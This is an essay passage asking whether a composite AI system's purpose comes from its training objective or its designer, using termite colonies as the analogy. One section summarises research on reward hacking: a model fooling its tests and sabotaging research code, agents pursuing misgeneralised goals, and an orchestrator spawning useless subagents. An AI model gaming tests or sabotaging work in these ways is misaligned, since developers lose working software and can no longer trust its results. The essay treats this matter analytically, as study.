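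Okasha also distinguishes between treating the products of selection as agents and treating selection itself as one, as people do when they talk about what Mother Nature wants. He thinks biologists can often justify the first, but that the second tends to cause confusion. This helps to answer the doubt about wanting, since a mound can have a purpose without selection wanting well-ventilated nests. Selection only needs to have produced colonies whose building rules exist because ventilation helped earlier colonies.

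Dennett and Okasha could disagree about a colony in which two unrelated queens share a nest and one queen's workers build a wall that cuts off the other's brood. If selection had favoured this behaviour, Dennett could find a reason for the wall, and Okasha could accept that the wall had a function. But Okasha would warn against asking what the colony as a whole was trying to achieve. A biologist who asked that would expect workers to put soil wherever it increased the colony's total number of daughter colonies, and would be wrong about the wall.

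In the sense that matters for the thesis about termites, a source of purpose doesn't have to want anything. If the history in the third step is true, selection can explain the mound's organisation and set its standard of success. Mounds have no purpose in the sense of something that somebody wants, and selection can't give them one. Nor can it give anyone a reason to care about the standard. A blocked mound is defective, but that doesn't mean any termite has failed in a duty. Dennett contrasts termites with people in human organisations, who may be badly mistaken about the larger scheme they are part of but "can wonder what it's all about".

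## The training objective as the source

If a source of purpose doesn't have to want anything, a training objective could be one. It might explain why a composite AI is organised as it is, and it sets a standard for judging the results.

In the comparison with termites, the composite corresponds to the colony, and the composite's score to the number of daughter colonies. A component's policy (how it responds to each input) corresponds to a worker's building rule, and the policy's parameters correspond to genes. The match is loose in one respect, because training usually changes a single composite in small steps, whereas selection needs a population of colonies that differ in how many daughter colonies they produce.

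Whether mound building serves a purpose of the termite colony as a whole depends largely on whether the traits behind it spread because they helped the colony or because they helped some members at the others' expense. For a composite AI, it depends on whether the training score measures the output of the whole system or of individual components.

### One retriever, two scores

Suppose a composite answers questions from a large library. A retriever finds passages, and a generator, a language model, reads them and writes an answer. The retriever can return 5 passages or 20. In this invented example, its recall, the share of questions for which the passages contain the answer, is 60% with 5 passages and 90% with 20. But the composite answers 70% of questions correctly with 5 passages and only 55% with 20.

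The generator causes the reversal. With 5 passages, it answers correctly 90% of the time when the answer is among them and 40% of the time when it has to rely on what it learned in training. Its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. With 20 passages, irrelevant text lowers the two rates to 60% and 10%, and overall accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55.

If developers train the retriever on its own recall, it will learn to return 20 passages, but if they train it on a team score, a training objective computed on the output of the whole composite, it will learn to return 5. A retriever that returns 20 passages is therefore excellent when judged by recall but defective when judged by the team score.

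A common method of reinforcement learning, called policy gradient, shows how a team score reaches a component. The composite makes many attempts at its task, and after each one training changes the component's parameters, θ, by an amount proportional to

*R* × ∇ log *π*(*a* | *x*)

Here *R* is the team score for that attempt, *x* is the input the component received, *a* is the action it took, and *π*(*a* | *x*) is the probability the policy gave that action. The gradient ∇ log *π* is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely. If the component acts several times in one attempt, the update sums the terms for each action. The higher the score, the more strongly the update pushes the parameters towards repeating the action, so actions that go with high scores become more common.

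The average of ∇ log *π* over the component's possible actions is zero, because probabilities add up to one and making one action likelier makes others less likely. The average change is therefore proportional to a covariance:

average change in θ ∝ Cov(*R*, ∇ log *π*)

Price's equation has the same form, with relative fitness in place of the score. In the retriever example, let *p* be the probability of returning 20 passages, and let a single parameter set the logarithm of the odds. The covariance is then *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference in score between 20 passages and 5. If *p* starts at 0.5, training on recall gives 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, so the retriever becomes more likely to return 20 passages. Training on accuracy gives 0.25 × (−0.15) = −0.0375, so it becomes more likely to return 5. *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of the retriever's choices. If the retriever always returned 5 passages,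 the variance would be zero and neither score could change its behaviour, just as selection has no effect among four queens with the same trait.

Training resembles selection among colonies only in form. A successful colony produces daughter colonies, while a successful attempt in training only changes the parameters slightly.

### Models that developers train separately

Many composites consist of connected models that were already trained. *SwarmBench* (2026), for example, tests existing models as orchestrators, the models that coordinate a team. It assigns each model that role through instructions in the prompt rather than further training.

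Training the components separately involves nothing like selection on the whole system. A retriever trained to maximise recall before anyone thought of the composite doesn't change when the composite gives wrong answers. Its training objective explains why it finds relevant passages and sets a standard for how well it should do so. If those passages also suit the generator, that is a lucky benefit, as when a tall mound keeps termites dry in a flood. The composite has no training objective of its own, so its purpose would have to come from elsewhere, most obviously from the person who put it together.

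This is probably the most common arrangement in deployed systems, though there seems to be no count. A business that rents its models from several companies usually can't train them together. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support. It describes a field that improves its multi-agent systems by trial and error, changing things like the number of agents or how they are organised, often without knowing which change helped.

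The best-known products are harder to classify. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys how developers train teams of language models. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can both run several agents in parallel, and sixteen copies of Claude once built a C compiler together. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's public documents don't disclose whether the companies trained for coordination.

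### Training only the coordinator

Training on a team score can also update one component while the others' parameters stay frozen. The clearest public example is Moonshot AI's Agent Swarm. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an orchestrator that creates subagents and divides a task among them. The subagents run on fixed versions of the model, saved partway through training. Training updates only the orchestrator and treats the subagents' replies as part of the orchestrator's environment, like web pages.

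Moonshot froze the subagents partly because of the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which component deserves credit for a result. Whether the final answer is right or wrong, some subagents may have worked well and others badly. The company also wanted to avoid the instability of training everything at once.

The orchestrator's score has three parts:

*r* = λ₁ × *r*(parallel) + λ₂ × *r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

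The performance term measures how well the whole team did the task. The parallel term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because otherwise it tended to end up doing all the work itself. But an orchestrator can raise the parallel term by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, which the report calls "spurious parallelism". The finish term counters this by rewarding subtasks that subagents complete. The weights on the parallel and finish terms, λ₁ and λ₂, fall to zero during training, so eventually only performance counts.

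Moonshot also limits time in a way that rewards dividing work sensibly. At each stage, it counts the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 4, 6 and 20, the stage counts as 21 steps. If the orchestrator divides the same 30 steps evenly among the subagents, the stage counts as 11.

On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the swarm scored 78.4% and the same model working alone scored 60.6%. On WideSearch, which requires broad searches, the scores were 79.0% and 72.7%. Some of these gains may come from extra computation rather than teamwork, because the step limit restricts elapsed time, not total computation. Fan and colleagues propose dividing a team's performance by that of a single agent with the same total budget, and counting only a ratio above 1 as a gain from collaboration. The ratio for BrowseComp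 is about 1.3, but without matched budgets it doesn't establish such a gain.

A frozen subagent is like the termite worker unrelated to its queen. The subagent's work can affect the team score, but the score cannot change how it responds to a given input. The orchestrator can learn to send clearer instructions, but this changes only the subagent's input. If Moonshot later replaced the frozen subagents with copies of the trained orchestrator, the team score would have shaped the subagents too. Until then, something like selection acts on the whole team's results but changes only the orchestrator. It can explain why the orchestrator splits up a search as it does, but not how a subagent reads a web page.

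Developers can also train a different component in this way. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes systems that train a search component while the model that writes the answers stays frozen. In the second stage of training one of these systems, QAgent, the searcher receives a reward of 1 if the frozen model answers correctly from what the searcher found, and 0 otherwise. This is the team score from the retriever example. Another system, s3, trained its searcher on general questions and then reached 76.6% accuracy on medical ones, compared with 71.8% for Search-R1, which trains searching and answering together. The survey takes this as a sign that such searchers learn more general skills, although one comparison between two systems is weak evidence.

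Agent Swarm is a product that people can use. Zhang reports that it grew from up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps in one version to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps in the next. Kimi's help page for the later version, *K2.6 Agent Swarm*, still gives the rule as "Freeze the Players, Train Only the Coach".

### Training every component

When developers train all the components on a team score, no component is in the position of an unrelated worker in a termite colony. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a question-answering system trained this way. It had three roles: one rewrote the question for a search engine, another selected among the documents found, and a third wrote the answer. Apart from penalties specific to each role, all three received the same score, which measured how closely the final answer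 matched the correct one. They also ran on one language model with shared parameters, which makes them more like clones than members of a family.

Credit assignment becomes harder with every component that developers add. Suppose ten components each do their part well 80% of the time, and the composite succeeds only if all ten do. When one component does its part well, the composite still fails 87% of the time, because the chance that the other nine all succeed is 0.8⁹, or about 0.13. Most of that component's good actions earn the same score as its bad ones. With two components, a good action would lead to success 80% of the time. The covariance still points in the right direction, because the other components' successes and failures average out over enough attempts, but that may take a great many attempts.

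Some methods try to separate the components' contributions, for example by comparing the team's score with the score it would have received if only one component had acted differently. This requires extra attempts, or a good way of predicting their results. Of the 84 works Zhang selected, only one explicitly makes this comparison for individual messages between agents. The selection isn't meant to represent the whole field, but it suggests that researchers more often give credit to an agent or a role than to anything finer.

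A pure team score is the form of training closest to colony-level selection, because it doesn't reward one component for doing better than another, and components don't compete for a place in the next version of the composite. Similarly, in a colony with one breeding pair, the within-colony part of Price's equation is zero. Developers can reintroduce conflict by adding scores for individual components, such as recall for the retriever. Zhang's collection contains 15 works that mix several kinds of reward and 10 that use a shared reward.

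Even a pure team score explains only part of what the components do. Training on it adjusts abilities that a language model had already learned from other objectives, so the score may explain how the model divides a question but not why it can produce grammatical sentences. Training on a team score also seems to be largely confined to research so far, and none of the three products that Zhang examines is known to use it.

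### Robots that evolved in teams

An older experiment shows what can happen when the members of a team do compete. In *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (2009), Waibel, Keller and Floreano bred small wheeled robots in a computer simulation. Each robot's genome set the strength of the connections in its simple neural network. Ten robots at a time spent three minutes in an arena half a metre square, pushing tokens towards a white wall. One robot could move a small token, but moving a large one took at least two.

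The researchers varied the makeup of the teams and the way they selected parents for the next generation. Each team consisted of either ten clones or ten robots with different genomes. Selection favoured either individual robots with high scores, whatever their team, or teams with high total scores. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 20 times on each of three tasks, with 100 teams and 300 generations in every run.

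Mixed teams with individual selection did best when there were only small tokens and each one earned a point for the robot that moved it. But mixed teams also tried ten times as many genomes, and their advantage disappeared when the number of genomes was equal. When there were only large tokens, each of which earned a point for every member of the team, clones did better than mixed teams by up to 70%.

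Clones again did best when the arena held both kinds of token. Mixed teams with individual selection collected most of the small tokens and very few of the large ones. A large token gave every robot in the team the same benefit, so helping to move it gave a robot no advantage over its teammates. A robot that collected small tokens kept those points for itself and still shared in the points from the large ones.

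Waibel and colleagues then showed how much the division of points among robots affected the teams' behavior. They evolved mixed teams under individual selection for 300 generations, giving 5 points to each of the two robots that moved a large token. These teams collected a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones. The researchers then gave 1 point to each of the ten members instead. A large token still earned 10 points in total, but by generation 500 the preference had reversed and the teams' performance had fallen significantly.

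Among clones, selecting teams rather than individuals made no significant difference in any task, because teammates had no genetic differences for selection to act on. Mixed teams under team selection kept collecting large tokens but improved inefficiently, again because of the credit assignment problem. New teams took their members from many old ones, so a poor robot could be kept because its team did well, and a good robot could be lost because its team did badly.

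The experiment supports the idea that the unit being scored can determine what evolves, but its results don't transfer directly to composite AI. All the robots did the same job, while a composite usually consists of specialists, and Waibel and colleagues warn that specialisation might change their results. Cooperation also collapsed only because the robots competed to become parents of the next generation. Something similar could happen if developers chose among rival drafting models by their individual scores, but not if they adjusted a single drafting model using the team's score.

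### Searching over whole arrangements

Developers can also keep the models fixed and search for a better way to connect them. *GPTSwarm* (Zhuge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats a team as a network and uses a policy gradient to learn which connections help. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), Hu, Lu and Clune have a language model write the program for a new arrangement, test it, add it to an archive and draw on the archive to write the next one.

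The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Hu and colleagues, takes the second approach further. The system keeps an archive of programs that write and correct software, all of which rely on a frozen language model. It picks a program from the archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. That program then rewrites its own code, and the result joins the archive if it still works. The best score on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. Each program is a single agent rather than a team, but one change the search found was a form of peer review.

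This search works much like colony-level selection. It acts on a population of whole arrangements, each of which passes most of its structure on to its descendants, and those with higher scores tend to have more descendants. Each descendant inherits its parent's arrangement as a unit, which avoids the problem that Waibel and colleagues had with mixed teams, whose members were separated in every generation. A peer-review step and the code that acts on its criticism can therefore be passed on together. The model inside is frozen, so the search explains the arrangement, but the model's abilities come from its earlier training.

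Some automated searches have nothing like a colony's fitness. *MAS-Zero* (2025), which appears in Zhang's collection, designs a new team for each problem and revises it without an answer key. It relies on a model to judge whether the design is working, so nothing outside the composite determines which designs are kept. Automated search of either kind still seems uncommon in deployed systems. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) places "meta agents" and "self-modifying hyperagents" under advanced topics.

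### What training rewards and what a system pursues

The main objection to treating the training objective as the source of purpose is that a system can score well in training while pursuing something else. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how this could happen in trained models that search for ways to reach a goal of their own. Training rewards such a model for its behaviour, so any goal that leads to the right behaviour in training will earn a high score. The paper compares this with human evolution, which favoured people who left descendants without making most people care about spreading their genes.

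Later experiments produced clear cases. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which it earned reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end. Its learned goal, the outcome it pursued, seemed to be reaching the end of the level.

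In another experiment, Shah, Varma and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022) trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a particular order alongside a partner that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even though it lost points. A composite AI could fail in the same way, because components that train together learn to rely on one another. An orchestrator trained with careful subagents might keep accepting subagent reports after somebody replaced those subagents with careless ones.

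In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a large language model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks whose tests it could fool. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other settings, such as by trying to sabotage the code of a research project. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The scoring was the same in both cases, so the score alone could not have determined what the model would pursue elsewhere.

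Moonshot's orchestrator may offer a milder example. *SwarmBench* measures how many subagents different models run at once and how much time this saves. Kimi K2.5 ran the most but saved no more time than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Early in K2.5's training, the score directly rewarded creating subagents, and a lasting tendency to do so may explain the result. The benchmark can't confirm this, since the models differ in many other ways.

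In spurious parallelism, an orchestrator creates useless subagents to earn the parallel reward. It does what its score rewards, but the score doesn't match what Moonshot wanted, so a better score might fix the problem. The agent that runs past the coin is a different problem, because it departs from a score that was clear. That problem calls for training in more varied situations, and even that can't cover every case.

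This does not by itself rule out the training objective as a source of purpose. A training objective can explain why a policy exists without being the policy's goal, just as the production of daughter colonies can explain why a termite builds until the air is still without being the termite's goal. The agent runs right because running right used to lead to the coin. We can tell which of the two linked effects mattered even more clearly than with termites, because we can read in the game's code that the points came from the coin and not from the end of the level.

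The objection matters little for a retriever that chooses whether to return 5 passages or 20, because it hardly has a goal that could go wrong and its score explains nearly everything about the choice. It matters more for an orchestrator that plans thousands of steps. The orchestrator may meet situations unlike any in its training, and then its learned goal predicts what it will do next better than its score does.

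Whether the agent succeeds also depends on the standard used. If the coin moves, the agent fails by the score. But by the selected-effect standard it may still be working properly, like a mound that keeps losing heat as earlier mounds did, even though the climate has turned cold.

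## The designer as the source

The designer is the other candidate for the part that selection plays among termite colonies. A person decided that the agent in the coin game would earn points for the coin, and a person chooses the score for every composite that developers train. In many composites, someone also writes the arrangement by hand. The case for the designer is clearest in a team of robots that build somewhat as termites do, because the robots were not trained.

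### Robots that build to order

*Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014) describes TERMES, a system of three small climbing robots and 48 foam bricks. Each robot carries one brick at a time, climbing over what the team has built to add it. No central computer directs the work, and the robots signal to one another only that they are nearby. They coordinate by stigmergy, which means that what a robot does with its brick depends on the bricks around it.

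Unlike termites, the robots build what a user has asked for. Before building starts, a program called a compiler turns the user's specification into a map, the structpath. The structpath gives the final height of the brick stack on each square of the ground plan and the direction in which robots must travel between neighbouring squares. Every robot gets the same structpath.

Finding the arrows is the hard part, because the robots are clumsy. They can climb or descend only one brick at a time, so every square needs a route that begins at the first brick (the seed), passes through the square and leaves the structure without a bigger step. They also can't push a brick into a gap between two others, so each row has to grow outwards from one starting point. The compiler works like this:

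1. It begins at the seed, where the robots will climb on.
2. It picks a square that has some of its arrows but not all, and draws an arrow from there to a neighbour and on in a straight line to the end of the row.
3. It checks for arrows that lead round in a circle, and for squares that have all their arrows but no usable way in or out.
4. If it finds either fault, it removes the latest arrows and tries others. If not, it goes back to step 2, until no arrows are missing.

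The search always ends, either by finding a structpath or by showing that none exists for that seed. In the worst case, however, the time it takes grows exponentially with the number of squares. Deng, Hua and colleagues therefore reformulated the problem in *Compiler for Scalable Construction by the TERMES Robot Collective*. According to *Reaching New Heights in Multi-Agent Collective Construction* (2024), their compiler can handle building areas with thousands of columns of blocks.

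The robots run the same program for every structure. A robot with a brick moves along the edge of the structure to the seed, climbs on and follows the arrows. On each square it checks three conditions. The stack there must be below its planned height. Every neighbouring stack with an arrow pointing to this one must be higher than it, or finished. Every neighbouring stack that this one's arrows point to must be level with it, unless the finished structure will have a cliff between them. If all three conditions hold, the robot moves to the next square and puts the brick down on the square it just left.

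Suppose a user wants three stacks in a row, with heights of 1, 2 and 1, and the seed is the first of them. The first robot finds the middle square empty, lower than the seed and level with the far square, so it puts its brick there. The second robot reaches the middle and finds the far square lower, so it carries its brick on to the far square. The third robot finds the middle and far stacks level, so it adds its brick to the middle and completes the structure. If the second robot had put its brick in the middle, the next one would have faced a drop of two bricks and got no further. No robot had to know what the others had done beyond what it could detect next to it.

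Werfel and colleagues prove that robots following these rules always finish the structure, however many there are and in whatever order they arrive. The main danger is a standstill in which no unfinished square can take a brick until another does. They show that two neighbouring squares can never block each other. If a square is blocked, a neighbour must be blocking it, and that neighbour may be blocked by another further on. They argue that this chain has to end at a square that can take a brick, because the arrows never form a circle.

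A user who wants the robots to build a castle instead of a pyramid changes only the structpath. The robots' program doesn't favour either shape. The user's choice explains why the bricks end up as a castle and makes a missing tower a mistake. A source of purpose has to do only these two things, so the purpose of a TERMES structure comes from the user, even though the robots' way of building draws heavily on termites.

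Unlike a termite worker, which has no plan of the mound, each TERMES robot carries a plan that gives the final height of every stack, and it tracks its position by counting squares from the seed. But the robot doesn't use the plan as a whole. It checks the heights of the squares around it and never calculates how much of the castle is left or which brick would be best to add next.

A user can also leave the exact result open. Werfel and colleagues wrote other rules under which robots lay a path one brick at a time and turn at random with a probability the user sets, so every run gives a different network of paths. A path is a mistake if it is so close to another that robots can't pass between them, but not if it is merely in an unexpected place. The designer can evidently set a standard without having a particular product in mind.

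Copying the termites' method more closely doesn't give a robot their purpose either. In *Validating a Termite-Inspired Construction Coordination Mechanism Using an Autonomous Robot*, Carey, Bardunias and colleagues (2021) tested a single robot with no map or target. It carried blocks along a short tunnel, dripping water as it went, and put each block down next to existing material once the relative humidity fell below 75%. In still air, the robot lengthened the tunnel. When a fan disturbed the air, or the robot had no water to drip, it closed the tunnel off. The researchers compare this with *Macrotermes michaelseni* in Namibia, which extends its mounds mostly on still nights in the rainy season.

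A sealed tunnel may help a colony keep its nest moist. The robot had no nest, and its tunnels were for testing whether humidity alone could produce this pattern of building. A tunnel that stayed open in front of the fan would have served that purpose just as well, because it would have counted against the hypothesis.

### Roles that people write

A person who builds a composite from language models by hand does something like the work of the TERMES user and compiler together. For example, the designer of the system that writes flood reports for a town council might use one language model throughout and write a prompt for each role. One copy finds rainfall records, another drafts the text, and a third checks every figure against its source. The designer also decides which outputs each copy sees and when the job is finished.

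This is a common way to divide labour. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, calls specialisation in today's AI collectives "often superficial". Developers frequently create it just by giving a general-purpose model different prompts, and the gains tend to come from working in parallel rather than from real specialists.

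If the roles are only prompts, it is easy to tell what the designer contributes. The prompts explain why one copy drafts and the other checks. Training can't explain this difference, because both copies have the same parameters and training, just as the robots' program can't explain why they built a castle. Training does explain why either copy can write a readable sentence.

The designer and the council also set the standard for the report. If the council asked about a low bridge and the report leaves it out, the report is bad, even if every copy did exactly what its training had rewarded.

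But a prompt gives the designer much less control than a structpath gives the user of TERMES. Nobody can prove that a model told to check every figure will do so. The prompt works through dispositions the model acquired in training, which the designer of the composite usually didn't influence and doesn't know in detail. Suppose training rewarded agreeable answers, so the checker approves almost any draft and a wrong river level reaches the council. This counts as a failure because the designer told the checker to check every figure, even though the model's training caused the error.

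So designers experiment, as Fan and colleagues found. The designer of the flood system might try ten versions of the checker's prompt on fifty old reports and keep the one that catches the most mistakes, without knowing why that wording works. The prompt would then have a history of variation and retention, like the sound-holes of violins.

I don't think this counts against her as the source.

A designer needs to have a goal in mind, but she can find the means by trial and error. If she tries several wordings of a prompt and keeps one because it catches mistakes, she already wanted to catch mistakes before she tried any of them. Cattle breeders likewise know what traits they want before they select for them.

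### Someone chose the score

When developers train a composite on a team score, the score explains much of what its parts do. In the invented example of the question-answering system, the retriever returned 5 passages rather than 20 because training rewarded right answers. Someone who thinks the designer is always the source can accept this and add that training rewarded right answers because a developer wanted them.

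A training score matters only because a designer picked it, and she could have picked another. Nobody picked the number of daughter colonies as the measure of a termite colony's success. Colonies that leave none simply have no descendants. On this argument, the score is the designer's tool, and both the explanation of the system and the standard for judging it trace back to her.

Developers treat scores as a means to an end. Moonshot, for example, used its reward for creating subagents only as a temporary aid. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report that pictures advanced AI as a collection of services, draws a general conceptual distinction between the rewards that researchers use to shape an agent's behaviour and the value of achieving the goal.

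Drexler also distinguishes between the trained agent, the system that trains it and the people who develop that system, and he assigns each its own purposes. Training algorithms also compete, in a way, but for developers' approval rather than for reward. Developers keep, change or discard an algorithm according to how well it performs and how promising it looks. If he is right, people carry out selection above the level of the training score.

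The search for the source of the retriever's purpose can stop with the developer, even though her wish for right answers has its own causes in her job, her upbringing and eventually human evolution. If the source were always whatever lies further back, it would be natural selection. But a source of purpose has to explain why this particular system is organised as it is and set the standard for it. Natural selection may explain why people want things, but it doesn't explain why a retriever returns 5 passages, and it has no bearing on whether an answer is right. The developer's wish does better on both counts.

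A stronger reply is that choosing a score doesn't settle what the score will favour. When Robert Page's team selected honeybees for stored pollen, the age at which workers began to forage changed too. A score favours whatever raises it under the conditions of training, including things nobody thought of. Drexler imagines a system with internet access whose objective is to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in prices and then crash a power grid, which the objective would favour even though the person who set it didn't choose a blackout.

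In TERMES, a proof guarantees that the rules produce the structure the user specified. Werfel and colleagues contrast their method with earlier projects that searched for building rules using genetic algorithms, which improve rules through repeated variation and selection. Those searches did not guarantee that the robots would build a given structure. Training a composite on a score provides no such guarantee either. The designer's aims can explain why the composite is trained on this score and not another, but they may not explain everything the training produces.

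### When the score departs from the intention

When the score and the designer's intention agree, nobody can tell which of them is the source of the system's purpose. As with a mound's two effects on carbon dioxide, we have to look at cases where they differ. Three questions help to separate them in those cases: which one could we have used to predict what the system did, which one explains why the system is as it is, and which one makes the result a failure?

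The experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which a language model learned to cheat on programming tasks, is a good test case for them. The model was asked to write programs that worked, but its score depended on passing the tests.

On the tasks themselves, the score is a better predictor of the model's behaviour than the designers' intention. The tasks asked for working programs, but someone who had studied the tests and their weak points would have expected cheating. Neither the score nor the intention would have predicted the model's misbehaviour in other settings, so a good prediction also has to take account of what the model learned.

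The score also explains why cheating became common, because attempts that cheated passed the tests, so training made them more likely. A person is needed to explain why there were programming tasks and tests at all, but a wish for working programs cannot explain why the model stopped producing them.

A program that fools its tests is a failure only because people want software that does its job, and the tests were supposed to stand in for that. By its score, the program is a success, and by the selected-effect standard, its disposition to cheat is working properly. A developer who finds such a program repairs the tests rather than concluding that she was wrong about what programs are for.

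The designer therefore determines what counts as failure here, while the score explains the behaviour. A source of purpose is supposed to do both, so a trained composite can have two partial sources, the designer and the score. A mound has one source, the success of past colonies, which can do both if selection among colonies did shape mound building. Termites had no designer whose wishes could conflict with that success.

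It seems better to say whether one is asking about behaviour or standards than to insist on a single answer. Those who care most about explaining behaviour will pick the score, and those who care most about standards will pick the designer. An engineer who wants to know what a composite will do next week should study what its training rewarded and what it learned. A customer deciding whether to ask for a refund should look at what she was promised.

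The designer's standard also has problems. It depends on whose intention counts. MacDiarmid and colleagues left the weaknesses in the tests on purpose because they wanted to study cheating, so a failure at programming was still useful to their experiment. Intentions can also be vague. The user of TERMES specifies the height of every stack, but "a good flood report" leaves a great deal open, and the designer may find out what she meant only when she sees a draft she dislikes. A composite can also do something welcome that nobody intended, such as adding a map of the streets most at risk. If the designer then rewrites the prompts so that every report has a map, providing one becomes part of the system's purpose.

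### Composites that nobody designed as a whole

All of this assumes that somebody designed the composite. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI assistant to advertise a sale. The assistant gets the text from one company's service and a picture from another's, and a third company's service buys the advertising space and decides who will see the advertisement. No developer trained these services together, and none of the companies planned the whole.

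Drexler expected advanced AI to look much like this. In his report, a service is a task performed for a client, which may be a person or another program. General intelligence would come from many such services, including some that develop new ones, rather than from a single all-purpose agent. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that the model fitted "today's reality quite well", although language models had taken the technology in directions he hadn't anticipated. Genewein and colleagues cite his report for the idea that a collective of AI systems may emerge from a market in services, whereas designers create others. They add that researchers understand such emergence poorly.

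Services from different companies needn't share a goal. Drexler points out that there is no standard way to combine the goals of several agents into one. Services may compete for the same job, or one may exist to find fault with another's work. A client can deal with one service and ignore its rival, which wouldn't be possible if the two were a single agent. Asking what all the services on a market are jointly trying to achieve would be a mistake, like asking the same about a colony in which two queens' families are working against each other.

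The shopkeeper's own job has a purpose, because she wants customers at her sale, and the advertisement fails if nobody hears about the sale. She sets that standard without designing anything. But her purpose doesn't explain why these services fit together as they do, since they worked this way before she came along.

Commercial survival could be a source of purpose in composite AI. Drexler contrasts organisms, which succeed by reproducing, with engineered systems, which succeed by being fit for a purpose. He adds that AI systems can best avoid being discarded by providing valuable services, which is also how they typically acquire resources. He calls such tendencies tropisms, after the way a plant grows towards light, and warns against mistaking them for a will. An economy can be said to "want" to grow only in the sense that an ecosystem can.

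Commercial survival could do what colony-level selection does only if whole composites differed in their arrangement, left different numbers of descendants because of it, and passed the arrangement on. A composite that gains a million customers is like a colony that grows very large, and a large colony that never produces winged offspring contributes nothing to the next generation. The closest equivalent of a daughter colony would be a second composite that somebody modeled on the first.

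Genewein and colleagues compare the code and designs of AI systems with genes, and the reusable material that the systems produce, such as software tools, papers and stored notes, with culture. A daughter composite could inherit exact copies of both. That would be far more reliable than inheritance in *Macrotermes*, where a young colony usually has to pick up its fungus from its surroundings. On an open market, though, much of the arrangement consists of who buys from whom, and there may be no file of that to copy.

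The outcome depends greatly on whether newcomers copy a whole arrangement or only its parts. Suppose businesses choose between two drafting services, A and B, and two checking services, C and D, and use all four combinations equally often. A works well with C, and B with D. Each business with a well-matched pair inspires 1.6 new businesses on average, and each with a badly matched pair inspires 0.4. If the new businesses copy the whole pair, the share of well-matched pairs rises from 50% to 80% in one round.

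Now suppose newcomers choose a drafter and a checker separately, according to how many successful businesses use each. Half of the businesses that use A have a good match and half a bad one, so A's average success is (1.6 + 0.4)/2, or 1. The same is true of B, C and D, so all four services stay equally common and half of the new pairs are badly matched again. In Price's equation, the covariance between arrangement and success is 0.3 either way, but when the drafter and checker are chosen separately, the difference between parents and offspring cancels it. The robots in mixed teams had a similar problem.

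Markets in services probably resemble the second case more than the first, since a customer can replace an unsatisfactory checker and keep the drafter. That would favour services that do reasonably well in many composites, but it could also favour a service that gains at the others' expense, such as a drafter that charges by the word and writes more than anyone needs. A composite may also prosper because it contains the best language model on the market, and not because of how its parts are arranged, just as a herd may be fast because each of its deer is fast.

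Customers can also choose things that don't serve their interests, just as a training score can fail to match what the developer intended. Drexler expects that competition could favour AI systems whose messages are "perversely appealing". The shopkeeper may keep paying for advertisements that flatter her taste but bring nobody to the sale. Purchases like hers would explain why the services are as they are, but the services would still fail at what she bought them for.

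Selection on whole composites is easier to imagine where one company sells a complete package and copies it for each new market. But such a package has a designer, and her approval decides which versions survive. Genewein and colleagues mention another possibility, the fully automated corporation. Suppose such a corporation used its profits to set up others with the same code and stored notes, those with better arrangements set up more, and no person reviewed the results. The founder's intention would explain how the first corporation was organised. After enough generations, the profits of earlier corporations might explain more about how later ones were organised than the founder's intention did. A corporation could then work perfectly by the standard of profit while doing nothing useful to her or anyone else.

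## What changes when the components can understand

The components of a fully automated corporation could know that the corporation exists to make a profit. No termite knows that its mound clears carbon dioxide from the nest, and this is one premise of the argument that the mound's purpose comes from selection.

The premise that termites don't understand the value of fresh air rules out a rival explanation of why they ventilate their mounds. If they did understand it, they might ventilate their mounds because they wanted fresh air, and the history of earlier colonies would explain at most how they came to want it. The premise can seem unnecessary because, if a building rule is for whichever effect explains why it exists, what termites know makes no difference to what the rule is for.

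AI components can represent the goal of the whole system, recognise the tests that shape them, take up goals that nobody gave them and write new instructions for one another. Each of these abilities gives some support to the rival explanation, some much more than others.

### Knowing the group's goal

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of language-model agents play a guessing game. Each agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents aren't shown one another's guesses or told how many agents are in the group. After each round, they are told only whether the total was too high or too low.

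Agents that know the goal can still fail to reach it. Suppose the guesses of ten agents must add up to 173, and every agent halves the remaining range each round. They all guess 25, for a total of 250, then 12, 18, 15, 16 and 17, for a total of 170. Then they are stuck, because ten equal guesses always add up to a multiple of ten. To win, they have to make different guesses, for instance three guessing 18 and seven guessing 17.

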